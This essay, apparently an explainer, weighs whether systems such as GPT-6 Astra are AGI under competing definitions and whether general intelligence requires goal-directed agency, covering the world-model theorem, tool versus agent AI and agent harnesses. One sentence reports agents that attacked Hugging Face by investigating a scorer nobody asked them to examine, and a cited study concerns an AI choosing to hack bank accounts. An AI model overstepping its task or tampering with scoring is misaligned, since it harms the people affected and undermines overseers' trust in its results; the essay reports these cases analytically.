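GPT-5's 57% looks like a long way from general intelligence. But in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, had already declared that AGI was here. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes Agüera y Arcas's reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

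1. Generality is about the range of things a system can do, not how well it does them.
2. To predict the next word of any text, a language model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world.
3. The trained model can therefore do an open-ended range of things that nobody directly trained it to do.
4. So language models are general, even if they do many things badly.

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Learning to predict text could plausibly teach a model about the world, because a model that has to continue "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had" will do better if it has learned that ice cream melts.

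One reply is that language doesn't play this role in people, since brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated. That seems fair, since his argument doesn't depend on how human brains work.

The phrase "can do" in the third step is a bigger problem. A language model will attempt almost any request, so we need a standard for when it has succeeded. DeepMind's definition of generality includes such a standard, and a very low one would make the models of 2023 general. DeepMind largely agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because its grid puts those models in the "general" column at the lowest level. They differ mainly over whether that level should be called AGI. *Definitional alignment before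 capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that DeepMind treats its Competent level as the one that matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

A critic can also question whether next-word prediction is one task. The training text includes recipes, legal judgments and computer programs, and developers then train their models on many other tasks. The models' breadth may therefore come from the variety of the data rather than from a single skill that transfers everywhere. The models would still be broad if this were true, but it would be a reason to expect worse results on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

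Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet. He said it would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. Like Chollet, he is judging how efficiently a system learns, so he could accept that language models have a wide range and still deny that they have general intelligence. Ben Goertzel said that Astra only does things he could do, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a demanding standard for a system that people want to compare with an ordinary adult.

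### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't easily imagine the problems we can't solve.

Simple counting supports part of this. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to *n* yes-or-no inputs must specify an answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such rules. With 60 inputs, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. Even if a brain could store 10¹⁶ bits, it could represent only an extremely small fraction of the rules for 60 inputs. The eye sends the brain far more than 60 signals at once, about a million.

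When LeCun made this sort of argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nearly all the rules in the calculation are patternless lists of answers that nobody would ever need to follow. People can learn chess, surgery and Welsh, so their intelligence is general in any ordinary sense.

Both points can be true. No finite system can do everything, so "general" always refers to some set of tasks, and each definition based on people uses a set that matters to people. This can produce odd results. For example, a machine that cured several diseases would score below 100% in *A Definition of AGI* if it couldn't keep a rhythm.

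*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also holds that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, and suggests dropping human performance as the reference point. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, including ones people can't do, though somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

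OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to date the creation of AGI to about that time, possibly to Astra. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI. Information Age reports that he attached particular importance to Astra's ability to operate a computer, for example by filling in forms and working through spreadsheets.

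Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

In March, Lex Fridman had already asked Huang on his podcast whether an AI that could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company would count as AGI, and Huang had answered, "I think we have achieved AGI." An opinion piece on NDTV observes that the company wouldn't have to survive to meet this test. An AI that built one briefly successful company would fall well short of the charter's "most economically valuable work".

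Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia benefits from enthusiasm about AI, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

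AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. It found evidence on several proposed aspects of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers can't explain from its design.

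OpenAI reported scores for Astra ranging from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These scores can't be used to compare Astra with people unless people take the same tests. AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from the more capable internal model that, according to OpenAI, produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped check the proof but did not find it.

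Marcus proposed one such test in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of raising the standard for AGI, because several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is reasonable, since hardly anyone could do eight of them.

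### One system under several definitions

Aguilera Briones applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels, human abilities and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds stronger than it is because the "well-educated adult" comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which requires AI to match that person across the board, not just on "many" tasks. The scoring was one person's judgement, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

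Astra is a harder case because it is much more capable, but some writers' answers still wouldn't depend on what it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to call it AGI because they called far weaker models AGI. LeCun would deny that it has general intelligence however well it performed, just as he denies that people have it.

Other verdicts would change with better evidence. If researchers compared Astra with skilled adults on a few hundred varied tasks, they could place it on DeepMind's scale. More results on a single benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, would not be enough. A copy of the website for *A Definition of AGI* from August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Apart from ARC Prize's own verdict, the verdicts in the table are therefore inferences from the definitions and the public evidence.

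| Definition or test | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Missing evidence on most jobs, and a choice about how to value work |
| $100 billion in profits | Not shown | Missing evidence about what Astra could earn |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least Emerging; Competent is undecided | Missing comparisons with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
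| *A Definition of AGI* | No, if the model itself must store new memories and its weights are frozen; otherwise undecided | A choice about whether saved notes count, then missing scores |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, as were the models of 2023 | Choice of definition |
| LeCun | No, and people don't have general intelligence either | Choice of definition |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown | Missing results, and a choice to set the standard above most people |
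| ARC Prize | Not claimed | Missing evidence about skills outside its games |

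## Whether general intelligence requires goal-directed agency

The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra depend on what it can do, and hardly at all on whether it has goals. Still, a system may need to pursue goals to do so many different things. Pursuing a goal does not make a system general, however, because many narrow systems do it.

### Agency without generality

AlphaGo pursues one goal, winning at Go, on a board of 361 points. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it and three other systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions of agency:

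- Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's direction. At 0 it acts only as someone dictates, and at 5 it performs all its tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter to people. Full control of a simulated world scores 3, the same as slight control over physical objects.
- Goal complexity runs from no goal at all to a system that can generate its own goals without limit.
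- Generality runs from no tasks to every cognitive task that people do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Agency doesn't require generality, and one clear case is enough to show this. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems and has the greatest effect on the world, yet it only drives. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude but much less general.

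The ratings are less helpful for the harder question of whether generality requires agency, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of the four dimensions of agency. A system that learns to do more kinds of task is therefore more of an agent by their definition. To answer the question, we have to define agency by the other three dimensions. Their highest level of generality covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks, and its definition doesn't mention goals or independence.

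### The argument that generality requires goals

Some definitions settle the question in advance. Voss requires goal-directed learning, and Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals. For definitions that don't mention goals, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general system can do most of the tasks that people can do.
2. Many of those tasks, such as organising a conference or tracing a fault in a boiler, involve planning several steps and gathering information along the way.
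3. A system that plans and gathers information to bring about an outcome is goal-directed.
4. Therefore, a general system is goal-directed.

The second step seems right, but the first two steps describe what a system can do, while the third describes what it is doing at a particular time. A locksmith who can open any safe isn't always trying to open one. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a general system can pursue a goal when somebody gives it one.

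Even the weaker conclusion assumes that the system must carry out the task. A travel agent can plan a trip to Peru without going there. A system that only wrote plans might be general by a definition based on knowledge and reasoning, but not by one based on completed tasks.

### The world-model theorem

A more technical argument comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent sufficiently capable of reaching many different goals must have an internal model of its environment. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model, since a robot that can look at the room doesn't need a stored description of it.

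According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators and video-generating programs, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Their theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then the hall, then the charger", or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then anyone who can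 query the policy can work out each probability to within:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose that a worn switch turns on a lamp 70% of the time, and a robot has to press it ten times. The robot bets either that the lamp will come on at most *r* times or that it will come on more than *r* times. If *r* is 6, a perfect robot bets on "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If *r* is 7, it bets on "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees the robot change its bet when *r* reaches 7 can infer that the switch works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

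Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the formula limits the model's error for the worn switch to 0.20 when the agent handles 101 subgoals and to 0.02 when it handles 10,001. The model can still be inaccurate about rare events.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need such a model. It has to pick the action most likely to produce its goal state, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices.

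They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents failed completely at some goals of every length. The average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can only partly see, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

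An agent needs less knowledge to reach new goals than to cope with a changed environment. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns changed environments. If a warning light always comes on at the moment a pump fails, a robot can plan well without knowing which causes which. Once somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the pump can still fail.

### Why the theorem does not show that general systems have goals

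The theorem assumes that an agent is good at reaching goals and proves that it has a model of the world. It does not prove the converse, that a system with a model of the world must have goals, so a separate argument is needed to show that general systems must have them.

The goal is also an input to the policy, like the destination a passenger gives a taxi driver. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can pursue any of a large set of goals on request. Their proof does not require the agent to pursue a goal without a request, or to prefer one request to another.

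The paper adds that its proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an imaginary table with a row for every combination of goal and history would encode a model if its entries were good enough.

The result does suggest that a general system without goals would be easy to turn into one that pursues them. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model makes it possible to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment.

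### Tools, services and the "Scientist AI"

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a very capable AI could be a tool instead of an agent. The post criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents* explains that, in Karnofsky's distinction, both kinds of system first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to a person.

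Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the driver to do anything. He thought we should picture AGI as this kind of tool by default. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the calculation might produce two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a tool would leave the choice to a person.

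This protection depends on people understanding the plans, the way a driver can see that a route goes through a lake. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that much of the benefit of an advanced system would come from plans too complicated for the user to understand, and someone who carried out such a plan could do harm without knowing it.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described a collection of AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could cover as many tasks as an AGI, although no single system would have a goal that spanned them all. An economy similarly produces many kinds of goods and services without having a goal of its own. Long projects that draw on many services are harder, because someone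 or something has to keep track of the overall aim. People could do this, but they would limit how fast the projects went.

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories that explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Richens and colleagues describe proposals of this type as essentially world models. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because it leaves open whether a world model can exist without an agent.

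A system that only makes predictions can still affect what it predicts. If people trust its forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post worried that a powerful predictor would choose self-fulfilling forecasts because those are the most accurate. Someone suggested in reply that a system designed to answer only the current question would have no reason to influence later ones. This doesn't solve the problem in the bank example, where the forecast affects the answer to the current question. The system's designers could instead have it predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

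A Scientist AI would also remain passive only as long as people used it passively. Someone could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans was to succeed, then write a short program to carry out the most promising one. The combination would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI, its most capable part, had not changed.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will displace tools for economic reasons and because they will be more intelligent. (The "want" in the title is a figure of speech.)

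The economic argument is that people usually want a result rather than advice, such as being taken somewhere rather than given directions. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of the process. Eventually the person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

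The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material melts at one of 1,000 temperature settings. A system that chooses its tests can try the middle setting, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat until it finds the melting point in about ten tests. A system that receives results for random settings might need a thousand or more to be equally precise. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

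But Gwern's sense of "agent" is very broad. He counts a network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. These choices can improve a system's answers without giving it any aim in the outside world. The procedure for finding the melting point is a few lines of fixed code, and it stops as soon as it has the answer. Language models are also a problem for the strongest form of the claim, because they acquired much of their breadth by predicting text they had no part in choosing.

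*Tools want to become agents* argues that if somebody asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since the AI is one of those resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want this because their users do. The same thing happens on a small scale in ordinary computing. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answered a question and, once they were reliable, letting them act on the answer.

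The economic prediction has held up well, since the leading AI companies now sell agents. But it is a prediction about what people will build. Even if nearly all AI systems become agents because people prefer them, that won't show that general intelligence requires goal-directed agency.

### How a harness makes an agent

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls a language model a "stateless inference engine", because by itself it keeps nothing between one reply and the next. A harness makes it an agent by running it in a loop. Suppose that a shop owner asks an agent to correct the Sunday opening time on her website, which should be 10 o'clock:

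1. **Goal.** The harness assembles a text that contains her request, a list of tools, such as reading a file or loading a page, and the format for requesting each one.
2. **Proposed action.** The model continues the text, one token at a time. Because of its training, it is likely to write a request in the right format, for example to read the file of opening times. So far, nothing has happened outside the model.
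3. **Tool call.** Ordinary code in the harness recognises the format, checks the request against its permissions and reads the file.
4. **Result.** The harness adds the contents of the file to the text. The file already gives 10 o'clock.
5. **Next turn.** The harness runs the same model on the longer text. An edit to the file no longer makes sense as a continuation, so the model requests the page itself, which turns out to be an old copy.

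The loop continues until the model writes a reply that contains no request, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or money. If *h* is the text so far, M is the model, *a* is the action it proposes and *o* is the result, each turn consists of:

a = M(h)

o = result of running a

new h = h + a + o

The system meets the working definition of goal-directed because it tried another route when the obvious one proved useless. Like the agents in the world-model theorem, it takes a goal and a history and returns an action. But the theorem applies only to agents that succeed often enough, and having this form does not show that the system does.

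If the harness stops after the second step and asks the owner to approve each action, the system is much closer to Karnofsky's tool. The difference can be a single setting, and the model has the same breadth of knowledge either way. This is good evidence that breadth and agency can come from different parts of a system. The separation isn't complete, though, because developers now train models to complete long tasks inside such loops. When hobbyists ran GPT-4 in simple loops in 2023, it often repeated steps without making progress.

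Foster contrasts these agents with older software that also runs without supervision, such as programs that restart failed servers. Developers specified in advance what those programs should do in each situation. A language-model agent decides what to do after it receives the goal, and it uses tools whose effects nobody has fully described to it. Foster concedes that the model is itself a fixed function when it runs, but his distinction is about how much the designers had to work out beforehand.

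### Whose goal it is

The goal of correcting the opening time depends on the shop owner, the harness and the model. The owner chose it, and if she had asked for a new photograph, the same software would have worked on that instead. The harness maintains the goal by including her request in the text on every turn. The model supplies the subgoals, such as checking whether the page is an old copy.

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point to a legal sense of "agent" that fits the owner's role. A legal agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and serves that person's purposes. An estate agent tries to sell a house because the owner wants to sell it. By this standard, the goal is the shop owner's, and the software only carries it out.

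That description fails when a system pursues something its principal didn't ask for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on tasks people had set, but nobody had asked them to investigate the scorer. One way to find where a goal comes from is to replace the parts of the system one at a time. If the goal disappears when the user changes the request, it came from the user. If it persists through new requests and a different harness, it probably belongs to the model.

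In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people's judgements of causation depended more on who chose the method than on who set the goal. Participants read about an AI system that made money by hacking into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had caused the losses. Just over 50 participants read each version of the story.

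| Who set the goal? | Who chose hacking? | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 82 | 62 |
| User | AI | 51 | 80 |
| AI | AI | 48 | 78 |

Letting the AI choose the method changed the ratings greatly, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. When the researchers described the AI as a language model plus a separate agentic component, participants considered the agentic component the greater cause. These are judgements about responsibility for a fictional crime, so they don't establish where a goal is located. They do suggest that few people will consider the AI's part minor just because the user set the goal.

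### Whether "agent" has become too broad

Benthall and Clark think the industry uses the word "agent" so loosely that it means very little. Companies often divide a job into several calls to a language model, label each one an agent and call the result a multi-agent system. Benthall and Clark compare this to dividing a program into subroutines, which doesn't give the parts any motivation or goals.

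They propose defining "agentic AI" by what companies actually sell, which is software that takes several steps within a business process. An autonomous robot that collected unknown creatures from the deep sea would not qualify, however well it coped. That is odd for a definition of agency, but the definition describes the market fairly well. They also expect many of these products to become narrower, because once a company has specified exactly what it wants, a small, purpose-built model may do the job more cheaply and reliably than a general one. If they are right, commercial agents could spread without becoming more general.

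Wilson and colleagues want a more demanding definition instead. They go back to the weak and strong definitions that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered in the 1990s. The weak one requires a system to operate independently, communicate, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong one adds features we usually associate with people, such as beliefs, intentions, obligations and emotions. AI researchers mostly adopted the weak one, which Wilson and colleagues think leaves out too much. They require an agent's actions to follow rationally from its beliefs and desires, in a way an observer can trace.

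Under the weak definition, a general system that carries out long jobs by itself is almost certainly an agent, because it needs the independence and initiative that the definition requires. A system that only answers questions could know just as much without being an agent. Under the strong definition, the agent that corrected the shop's opening time might not qualify either. None of the arguments above shows that a more general system would need emotions or a sense of obligation.
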